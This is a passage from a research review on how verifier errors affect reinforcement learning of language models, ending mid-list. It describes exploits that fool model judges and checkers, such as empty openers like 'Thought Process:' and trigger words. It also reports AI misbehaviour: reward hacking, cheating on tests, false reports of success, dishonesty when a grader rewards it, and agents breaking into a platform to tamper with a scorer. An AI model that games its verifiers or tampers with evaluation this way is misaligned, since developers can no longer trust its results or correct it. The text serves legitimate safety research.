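A wrong key does this kind of damage only if the policy sometimes gives the answer it contains. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls such labels active. If the policy never gives the answer, the label is inactive. All outputs then fail, all advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing from the question. Labels drawn from a model's own mistakes are especially harmful because they are answers the model already gives, so they are always active. They are also easy for the model to match. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones.

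Labels that a policy rarely matches can still do harm. When Zhu and Kang used random integers between 1 and 1,000 as labels, accuracy dropped well below that of the untrained model. They don't isolate the cause, but GRPO's normalisation may contribute, because it gives a very large advantage to the only output in a group that matches the label.

Tolerance can differ even for the same type of error. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also used a model's most common wrong answers as labels, but their models tolerated more errors than Zhu and Kang's. With 30% of labels wrong, most combinations of model and subject stayed close to their results with clean labels. Qwen models held up in mathematics and science with as many as 70% wrong, while Qwen on graph puzzles and Llama on mathematics deteriorated from 50%. The difference between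 the findings may partly reflect what counts as close, since Zhu and Kang's model scored only a little over 3 points lower on MATH-500 when half the labels were wrong.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the differences to what a model learned before reinforcement learning. Llama's training reward rose about equally fast whatever the share of wrong labels, which suggests that it was memorising answers. Models that tolerated wrong labels improved more gradually, and their reasoning more often supported their answers. Training a small Llama model on additional mathematics text and worked reasoning made it tolerant too. A developer therefore cannot assume that an error rate tolerable for one model or subject will be tolerable for another.

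Studies of verifiers' natural errors are just as mixed. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaky Python tests Zhang studied inflated the training reward but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues found that a rule-based checker's wrongful rejections lowered the final score from 54.46% to 51.82%. Yan and colleagues found that model judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. On a balanced set of answers, 81% accuracy corresponds to a *J* of 0.62. Random errors at that rate should only have slowed learning, so the judges' errors were probably not random.

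### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often a verifier errs can compensate. Cai and colleagues (2025), whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, proposed two methods. The first, a backward correction, subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward and divides the result by *J*. A wrong output's average reward equals the false-positive rate and a correct output's is *J* higher, so the correction restores the right averages, 0 for wrong outputs and 1 for correct ones.

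The corrected rewards are right on average but more variable. With both error rates at 40%, an accepted output counts as +3 and a rejected one as −2, so individual updates swing widely, and the swings grow as *J* approaches zero. GRPO's normalisation would cancel the correction's subtraction and division, so the correction has to be applied after normalisation.

The second method, a forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate. Cai and colleagues estimated this rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rejected outputs. When they made a checker reject correct answers because of their format, the correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Uncorrected errors can also damage abilities outside the training task. In one of their experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a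 general science test fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

Both methods assume random errors, so they fail when answer keys are wrong. When half of the keys in Zhu and Kang's data were wrong, the forward correction did no better than ordinary GRPO, even when it was given the true error rates. Four other modifications of the algorithm also failed. Correcting the keys is more promising. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* replaces a suspect key with the policy's majority answer if that answer is becoming more common and has stayed the same over several updates. This raised scores on benchmarks similar to the training data by an average of 3.6% to 3.9%. However, the method relies on the majority answer being right, which is least likely on the hardest questions.

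### Do false positives cost more than false negatives?

A model can learn at different speeds from two verifiers with the same *J*, because *σ*(*p*) depends on the kind of error. The equation implies that false positives slow learning more while the policy is wrong more than half the time, and false negatives slow it more after that. This fits the two code-generation runs with a *J* of 0.3, where the model solved few problems throughout. It reached 16.0% with false negatives only and 14.6% with false positives only.

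The answer is different for rejection sampling because it trains only on accepted outputs. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write complete video games from short descriptions. In each round, the model wrote eight games per description. The researchers kept the games that started without errors in a game engine and trained a fresh copy of the model on those games and 111 reference games. They tested the result on 25 descriptions from genres they had left out of the training set.

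The share of new games that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, 30.9% and 42.2% over three rounds. To test whether the strict check caused the improvement, Zhou and colleagues repeated the first round with a lenient check that only opened the project and ignored most errors. It accepted 887 of 888 games, of which 73 passed the strict check. They trained on the same number of games as before, 67, but 54 of these were broken. The new model's games launched cleanly 8.6% of the time, no better than the original 8.8%.

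The strict check would accept an empty project that launches cleanly, so passing it does not show that a game is good. As scored by a model judge not used in training, the share of games that both launched and matched their description rose from 5.0% to 14.4%. The policy therefore learned more than how to pass the check, but about two-thirds of the games that launched in the final round did not match their description.

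The researchers then measured the value of precision on introductory programming problems. They built training sets of 1,300 programs each and varied the share that passed all the tests. The table shows how much each set improved a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over 23 training runs, and the gain one would expect if it were proportional to precision:

| Precision of the training set | Gain (points) | Gain if proportional to precision |
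|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to the share of correct programs. The wrong programs contributed roughly nothing and took up places that correct ones could have filled. In another comparison, the effect depended on the kind of wrong program. Training on programs that passed at least half of the tests, but not all of them, raised accuracy by 2.1 points, compared with 5.2 points for fully correct programs. Training on programs that failed at least one test and only needed valid syntax left first-attempt accuracy unchanged and reduced the share of problems the model could solve in eight attempts by 3.2 points.

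False negatives have almost no effect on accuracy in this setting. Zhou and colleagues drew 48 programs per problem and hid three quarters of the correct ones, but kept the number of training programs for each problem the same. Accuracy changed by −0.03 points (95% interval −0.74 to +0.63). When they instead replaced a quarter of the training set with wrong programs, accuracy fell by 1.58 points.

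Using a strict verifier takes little compute only if the policy can produce enough correct outputs to fill the quota. The strict launch check accepted 8% of the games, so each accepted game required about twelve attempts. On harder problems, a verifier that rejects most correct outputs may leave no examples. But extra attempts do little to make up for an imprecise verifier. Drawing 32 programs per problem instead of 8 added 1.6 points with the strict test but gave no measurable gain with a test that accepted partly correct programs.

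Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with GRPO, using either a 25% false-positive rate or a 25% false-negative rate. *J* was 0.75 in both cases. The results are averages over eight runs:

| | No errors | 25% false positives | 25% false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all outputs had the same reward | 48.8% | 36.7% | 14.1% |
| Average size of the updates (gradient norm) | 0.293 | 0.318 | 0.405 |
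| Share of the policy's outputs that were correct | 69.6% | 62.9% | 60.8% |

False negatives now did at least as much harm as false positives. The policy solved many of the training problems on all eight attempts, and GRPO makes no update from those attempts when an accurate verifier gives them equal rewards. Wrongful rejections made the rewards unequal, which produced larger updates that pushed the policy away from correct programs. On new problems, the policy trained with false negatives scored 1.9 points lower than the one trained with false positives, but the interval (−5.1 to +1.0) includes zero. The pattern agrees with the equation, since the policy was right more than half the time.

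Precision is therefore the better guide to a verifier for rejection sampling, and *J* for GRPO. The choice of metric matters when comparing two of the audited mathematics verifiers, AceMath-7B-RM and the language-model judge, whose *J* values are fairly close. If their errors were random and the policy were right half the time, then by the equation GRPO would learn at 63% of full speed with AceMath and 51% with the judge. The gap is wider for rejection sampling, where 97% of the outputs AceMath accepted would be correct, compared with 71% for the judge.

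## What happens when a model can learn to trigger the verifier's errors?

When a policy can trigger a false positive, it often learns to do so during training. Its performance usually stalls if it can produce the trigger and still do the task, but can fall almost to zero if producing the trigger replaces doing the task, even when the verifier made few mistakes at the start.

### Planting errors in an arithmetic verifier

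Egashira and colleagues studied this with problems whose answers a program can compute exactly, so they always had an oracle. Each problem is a chain of three to six decimal numbers to add or subtract, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. In each step, the policy produced four outputs for each of 64 new questions. The researchers planted one kind of error at a time in an otherwise perfect verifier and observed four outcomes:

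- In an ideal run, the verifier makes almost no errors and the oracle reward rises to its highest level.
- In a delayed run, the oracle reward rises more slowly but ends at a similar level.
- In a plateau, the oracle reward rises and then settles well below that level.
- In a collapse, the oracle reward eventually falls.

The table shows how many new problems the trained models solved on a single attempt. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

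| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delayed |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delayed |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delayed |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
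| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policies learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to err. Both still had to get the sum right to earn a reward, so their accuracy improved after a delay. But if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy has no way to avoid the error and learns nothing about that subject.

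When the verifier systematically accepted near misses, the model could earn reward without being right, and the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every output then earned the same reward, so GRPO had few reward differences to learn from. Accepting answers up to 100% off, instead of 10%, made little difference, lowering Qwen's final accuracy only from 69.2% to 66.9%.

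The two trigger words had different effects because they led to different behaviour. Models trained with "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution, while models trained with "python" wrote code they could not run, followed by a made-up result. The "Certainly" run also left Qwen's underlying ability intact. Given 16 attempts per problem, Qwen solved 90.0% of problems after that run, compared with 91.0% after clean training. After the "python" run, it solved only 4.0%, down from 86.2% before any training.

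The *J* analysis for random errors does not predict this collapse. The "python" verifier never rejected a correct answer, so *J* could not fall below zero, and at worst the analysis would predict a standstill.

### How a rare trigger becomes common

Suppose that 20% of a policy's outputs are correct and another 5% contain the trigger and are wrong. The verifier's false-positive rate is only about 6%, and *J* is 0.94. With the group and batch sizes of this experiment, GRPO can still make the trigger common:

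1. Each step has 256 outputs, and about 13 of them contain the trigger. The verifier accepts these along with about 51 correct ones.
2. On average, a group of four has one accepted output. In such a group, the accepted output gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. These numbers are the same whether the accepted output is correct or merely contains the trigger.
3. The update makes the accepted outputs more likely, including the trigger and whatever behaviour accompanies it.
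4. The trigger appears more often in the next step, so training reinforces it more often. If it reached half of all outputs while 20% were still correct, the average advantage of an accepted output would drop to about +0.65. But 128 outputs would contain the trigger instead of 13, and the total push towards it would be almost four times as strong.
5. When three outputs in a group contain the trigger and the fourth is a genuine attempt that fails, the failed attempt gets −1.73. The policy moves away from genuine attempts. Once every output contains the trigger, all advantages are zero and learning stops.

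The trigger does not always spread, because correct outputs earn the same advantage and compete with it. Whichever is more common at the start gets more of the updates. The trigger has an edge if the same word works on every question, since the policy must work out each correct answer separately. But improvements in arithmetic also carry over between questions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds that sharing parameters across questions can suppress reward hacking as well as amplify it.

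For a policy to exploit a trigger, the trigger must also yield more reward than doing the task. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with verifiers that accepted outputs containing "python" only some of the time. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's oracle reward fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. When the trigger worked 50% of the time, the policy did not exploit it.

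A comparison of success rates may explain this. Outputs with made-up results are almost always wrong, so they pass only as often as the trigger works, while genuine attempts pass as often as they are correct. Once the policy solves more than half of the problems, a trigger that works half the time earns less reward than doing the arithmetic. But on problems the policy mostly fails, even an unreliable trigger would earn more. Gupta and Joshi describe a consistent result from Wu and Tang, whose policies could overwrite the program that evaluated them and learned to do so most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce.

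### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues propose a measure of whether a trigger goes together with good work. The conditional advantage of a trigger *t* is the average advantage that outputs containing it would receive from the oracle:

$$C(t) = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of outputs that contain the trigger, and *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>n</sub> are the GRPO advantages those outputs would get under the oracle's rewards. For example, if a policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the standard deviation of the oracle's rewards is 0.4. If its outputs with the trigger are correct 30% of the time, the conditional advantage on that question is (0.3 − 0.2)/0.4 = 0.25.

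To test the measure, the researchers sampled 9,216 outputs before training and looked for three-word phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. They picked 29 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and 22 with a negative one, and trained a separate OLMo model with each phrase as the trigger. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
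|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A verifier's initial false-positive rate, which is roughly the frequency of the trigger phrase, predicts these results poorly. The two more common phrases gave the verifier similar initial error rates, but one run plateaued and the other collapsed. The phrase "to the result" appears in normal working, as in "add 776.7711 to the result", so a policy can use it constantly and still calculate. The phrase "reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the policy learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering.

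Conditional advantage alone is not enough either. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, but "let me verify" was half as common and did no visible harm. Correct solutions rarely contained it, so it faded as the policy improved. "Add the first" was equally rare but spread, because correct solutions often contain it and training reinforced the phrase along with correctness. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical analysis, lists "correctness-to-hack leakage" as one of two ways wrong outputs become a larger share of what the verifier accepts.

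Other comparisons also show that the number of verifier errors is a poor guide to how well the policy will turn out. Egashira and colleagues changed a verifier that tolerated near misses on both sides of the correct answer so that it tolerated only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the policy ended up worse, especially with OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided tolerance pushes the policy steadily towards overestimates or underestimates. In *Wrong the Same Way*, two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

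Conditional advantage has a serious drawback as a forecasting tool because calculating it requires an oracle and a known trigger, and a developer who knew the trigger could simply fix the verifier. In the test, even a "rare" phrase appeared in about one output in twenty, so the results provide little evidence about a flaw that affects one in 10,000. Each phrase had a single training run, and 18 of the 51 runs stopped early because of a time limit.

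### Mixing in an oracle

An occasional check by an oracle can help if the policy has only stalled. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the flawed verifier and the oracle during training. When they used the oracle in one step out of ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. With "python" as the trigger, the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the oracle in every second step.

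In most of these runs, the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work, and the flawed verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. The flawed verifier then accepted everything and caused no further updates, so all the useful learning came from the oracle steps. Plateaus are easy to repair because nothing undoes that learning, whereas in a collapsing run the flawed verifier still pushes the policy towards made-up results between oracle steps. An oracle that has to check half of all training outputs is also unrealistic for most tasks.

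### Model judges that accept empty answers

Real model judges have flaws much like the planted trigger words. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that collapsed because of such a flaw. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions using REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO. The judge was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, which saw the reference answer each time. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). On 5,000 separate questions, 94.26% of its responses were only the words "Thought Process:", and nearly all the others were similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

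The researchers then tested ten such responses on a range of judges. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers such as "Solution" in English or another language. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. The table compares these rates, over five sets of questions, with each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary answers with human labels:

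| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty answers accepted (average) | Empty answers accepted (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of how often it accepts empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B is five points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B but accepts empty answers five times as often. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare their own solution with the reference, ignoring the response. Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which supports this explanation for mathematics.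 On more general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so there must be other causes.

GPT-4o's results also matter for the experiments by Huang and colleagues, who used it as a stand-in for an oracle. Its scores revealed that the policy was hacking their fine-tuned judge, but if GPT-4o also accepted some of the empty answers, the policy's true performance was even lower than they measured.

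That judge was more accurate than the one it replaced but easier to exploit. The same thing happened with other training data. On a second mathematics dataset, the policy's best average score was 55.5% with the fine-tuned judge and 58.7% with the rule-based checker alone. After training on general science questions with the fine-tuned judge, the policy scored 35.9% on a graduate-level test, down from 36.4% before training. With the rule-based checker alone, it scored 41.4%.

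The fine-tuning data may explain the mismatch. Huang and colleagues trained the judge on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's, all about answers from a capable reasoning model. These answers were serious attempts, like those in the accuracy test, so training on them was unlikely to make the judge better at rejecting a lone bracket.

Attacking a judge directly reveals more than an accuracy test but still does not show what a policy will exploit. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of deceptive answer on 471 problems. Fine-tuning the judge raised its acceptance of answers that begin with a claim to be correct from 21.7% to 35.0%, but lowered its acceptance of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%. Yet the policy found two exploits against the fine-tuned judge, one of which was gibberish, and none against the original. Another judge, general-verifier, accepted gibberish 18.1%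 of the time, but training against it showed no sign of hacking.

### Exploits without a model judge

Programs that check answers by rule can also have exploitable flaws. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* studied puzzles in which a model must find a rule that explains some examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The verifier worked as written, but its specification had a gap because it checked only whether the output classified the examples correctly. Models trained with it stopped looking for rules and listed the right label for each example. Gupta and Joshi report that one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks, and that the verifier reward and the true reward began to diverge after about 250 steps.

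But many natural false positives never spread. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong programs that passed Zhang's leaky Python tests did not become more common over 800 training steps. Part of the reason may be that each test suite has its own gaps. A bug that passes one task's tests usually fails another's, so the policy can't learn one exploit and reuse it across tasks, whereas "Thought Process:" fools the verifier on almost any question. If this explanation is right, a few flaws that affect every task are more dangerous than many that each affect one.

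### When the policy never finds the flaw

Whether a flaw can be exploited depends on the policy as well as the verifier. Egashira and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions. It never wrote "python", so the flaw that ruined the other models had no effect. But accepting near misses, which had only stalled the other models, made this one collapse at most of the tolerances tested. It could already produce nearly correct answers, so the reward did little to favor exact ones. Some triggers are also hard to produce. When the verifier accepted wrong answers of a certain length, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the flaw only delayed training.

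Whether a run collapses also depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Li, Wu and Liu trained a policy on mathematics ten times against the same kind of judge. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs within about 170 steps, and five did not. Many studies in this area have only one run per setting, and that run could easily have had the opposite outcome. Egashira and colleagues, however, repeated their main experiments three times and found the same pattern of outcomes.

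It is uncertain how far these results extend to the largest models. Egashira and colleagues found the same outcomes with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they used the same arithmetic task and planted errors. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few of the policies have more than 32 billion parameters. A stronger policy could solve more problems without a trigger, and so gain less reward from using one, but it could also find triggers that a weaker policy never produces.

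Exploits can also appear late. In another study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Wang, Hao and colleagues planted eight biases in model judges. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but not the other two. A developer who stopped after 400 steps would have missed at least one exploit.

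## Why is a weak verifier a safety problem as well as a performance problem?

A weak verifier can do harm that tests of the trained task do not reveal. Measuring true performance on the task exposes stalled learning and collapse. But a model rewarded for cheating may also learn to misbehave elsewhere, or to pursue the grader's approval instead of the task. Experiments show that cheating can have wider effects, although their results differ on how far misbehaviour spreads. A weak verifier is also dangerous when AI systems carry out safety research, because flawed results that pass an automated check can persuade developers that a dangerous model is safe. This second concern is so far supported mostly by argument rather than experiments.

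### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) found it in models that had learned to hack coding tasks. These models went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims (as described in Jose and Stastny, *Shallow Beliefs*, 2026).

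Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that correct programs would fail and cheating would earn the reward. The model's instructions included hints about how to cheat. By the end of the 24 steps of GRPO training, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time.

The researchers then looked for misconduct outside programming. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to prevent the installation of a system that detects misalignment. In another, it was a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. An automated auditor called Petri also held conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge model scored them on eight measures. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned.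 Averaged over all ten measures (the two scenarios and Petri's eight), the hacking models scored between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the run, where higher is worse. Scores were lower when the researchers repaired the tests so that cheating no longer worked.

Changing the prompt also weakened the link. Jose and Stastny added an inoculation prompt, which told the model during training that its only goal was to pass the tests and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour. The model still learned to hack, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never hacked. Models trained with and without the prompt were rewarded for the same cheating, so the reward alone cannot explain the misalignment. A likely explanation is that models already associate cheating with bad character, so training that reinforces cheating also reinforces that character unless the instructions make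 cheating legitimate.

Jose and Stastny could not provide this protection in advance. They fine-tuned the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had never seen the documents. A developer relying on the model's stated views would have expected it to score better than those models.

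Hacking can also spread without reinforcement learning. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on demonstrations of harmless hacks. The models then hacked in new ways and sometimes gave harmful answers. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found that reinforcement learning amplifies hacking and spreads it beyond the original task, even when only 1% of the earlier training examples contained hacks.

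### When hacking stays narrow

Other models have learned to hack without any wider misconduct. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on varied programming tasks that could be hacked, but never told the models that the hacks existed. Both models learned to hack reliably and also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game.

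Both models, however, scored close to zero on the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test, which it had also failed before training. Petri audits showed no significant difference between the trained and untrained versions of GPT-OSS-120B. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke misalignment by reversing the inoculation prompt partway through training. They began telling the model that hacking was unsafe and completely unacceptable, so every further hack was also disobedience. The reward dipped and recovered, but the misalignment scores hardly changed.

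Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that their models learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, rather than a general drive for reward. In unfamiliar settings, the models often tried one exploit and stopped, or missed exploits that were obvious to the researchers. A model with a strong general drive for reward would presumably have searched harder.

A replication by the UK AI Security Institute falls between these results. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, its models hacked consistently but became misaligned only in some runs. Jose and Stastny report that the replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts.

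It is unclear why the findings differ. Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that their two models are immune, because both became broadly misaligned after supervised training on bad examples. Their training may have been too short, or the variety of hacks may have kept the models from forming a single identity as a cheater. The difference may instead arise because telling a model about hacks beforehand leads it to treat hacking as one trait with bad associations. Jose and Stastny gave such hints, and Anthropic's study used synthetic documents about hacking.

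Experiments that change one of these factors at a time could settle much of the disagreement. If associations cause the spread, then adding hints about hacking to Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks should produce misconduct, and an inoculation prompt should remove it without changing the rate of hacking. If models mostly learn tricks, misconduct should stay rare when there is no score to gain, regardless of how the instructions describe hacking. Each condition would need several runs because the institute's results varied between runs.

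### Learning to please the grader

Yudelson and Ivanov's models still pursued apparent success where they could easily work out how they were scored. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define a related tendency, reward-seeking, as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards doing the task, a model aiming for the grader's approval behaves identically to one aiming to do the task.

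Højmark and colleagues separate the two by changing what a model believes:

1. They generate thousands of documents in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

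If *f* is the behaviour, *G* the grader and *D* the other authority, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is the rate of *f* when the grader wants it and the other authority does not, and the second is the rate when their preferences are swapped. A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the other authority.

The researchers applied this method to checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 model. This training aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

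| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint was honest when it believed that honesty earned reward and mostly dishonest when it believed the opposite. Its willingness to falsify reports followed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap changed little, so the later checkpoints were not simply more responsive to any authority.

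Training on hackable tasks had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack. On one coding preference, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for GPT-OSS-120B and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. Yudelson and Ivanov started from the same two models and found almost no broad misalignment, so a model can become much more sensitive to its grader without becoming generally malicious.

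The models' written reasoning also suggests this. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) describe elaborate reasoning about evaluation and reward by the end of capabilities training, sometimes so tangled that they could not tell whether the model thought it was being tested. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that the model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions. But written reasoning is an incomplete record. An Anthropic analysis of Claude Opus 4.8, cited by Højmark and colleagues, found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned a grader.

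*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critique of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's work, quotes their statements that reasoning about a grader does no harm by itself and that successful hacking remained very rare during the training they studied. If reward-seeking grew while the model seldom fooled its graders, then reducing false positives may not be enough to prevent it, because even a verifier that makes no mistakes gives full reward to a model that optimizes only for the verdict.

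Verifier errors give such a model something to gain from ignoring its developers' intentions. Højmark and colleagues warn that the model's behaviour is least predictable when the grader is flawed or absent, as it often is in the model's work after training. Their evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and does not show how much of the tendency would survive safety training.

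In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Greenblatt's summary, the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigation did not establish whether flawed rewards in training had caused this behaviour, but the incident shows that agents pursuing a score can do serious damage without being broadly malicious.

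### Flawed results in automated safety research

Verifier errors can also cause harm through flawed safety research, even if every model involved is trying to help. A leading plan for making very advanced AI safe is to have each generation of models do the research that shows the next generation is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this plan could lead developers to deploy a dangerous model while sincerely believing it is safe.

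The argument concerns tasks that have no clear standard of success and that humans judge with systematic errors, such as deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour in situations too dangerous to try. If reviewers consistently miss certain mistakes in such work, training on their approval favours those mistakes. The reviewers are then a verifier with systematic false positives, and training can spread persuasive but wrong research in the same way that it spread trigger phrases in the arithmetic experiments.

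Correct results can also mislead if people combine them carelessly. Suppose a safe model would pass each of ten tests, and a scheming model, one that covertly pursues a hidden goal, would pass each test half the time. A developer who starts from even odds and sees ten passes would put the probability of scheming at about 0.1% if the tests are independent. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a flaw that lets any model pass, the probability is about 9%. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared flaws to be more common in automated research, because the AIs doing the research share weights and training data. These AIs can also produce more studies than people can review carefully.

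In most fields, later experience exposes such mistakes. In safety research, that experience may be the deployment of a misaligned model, so Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers cannot rely on trial and error. They cite company reports that on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

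Automating the writing of experiment code is riskier than it looks, because code can run, pass its tests and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a scoring program might count an empty response as a safe refusal. It would then give high scores to any training method that makes a model return empty responses, and repeating the experiment would give the same misleading result. Researchers are also less likely to look for a bug when they get the result they hoped for. Improving a method by its results alone therefore removes only the errors that show up in those results, and finding the others requires someone who understands the code.

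Independent checks appear uncommon even in today's alignment research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) estimated from a pilot study of ten papers that at most 27.8% of papers in the field include independent verification. The sample is tiny, and only one person coded it.

### What automated researchers have achieved

The best evidence for automated safety research comes from work that developers can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception, reward hacking and compliance with harmful requests. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes to train a small model.

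The study's design made the checks harder to game:

- Each method's score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed.
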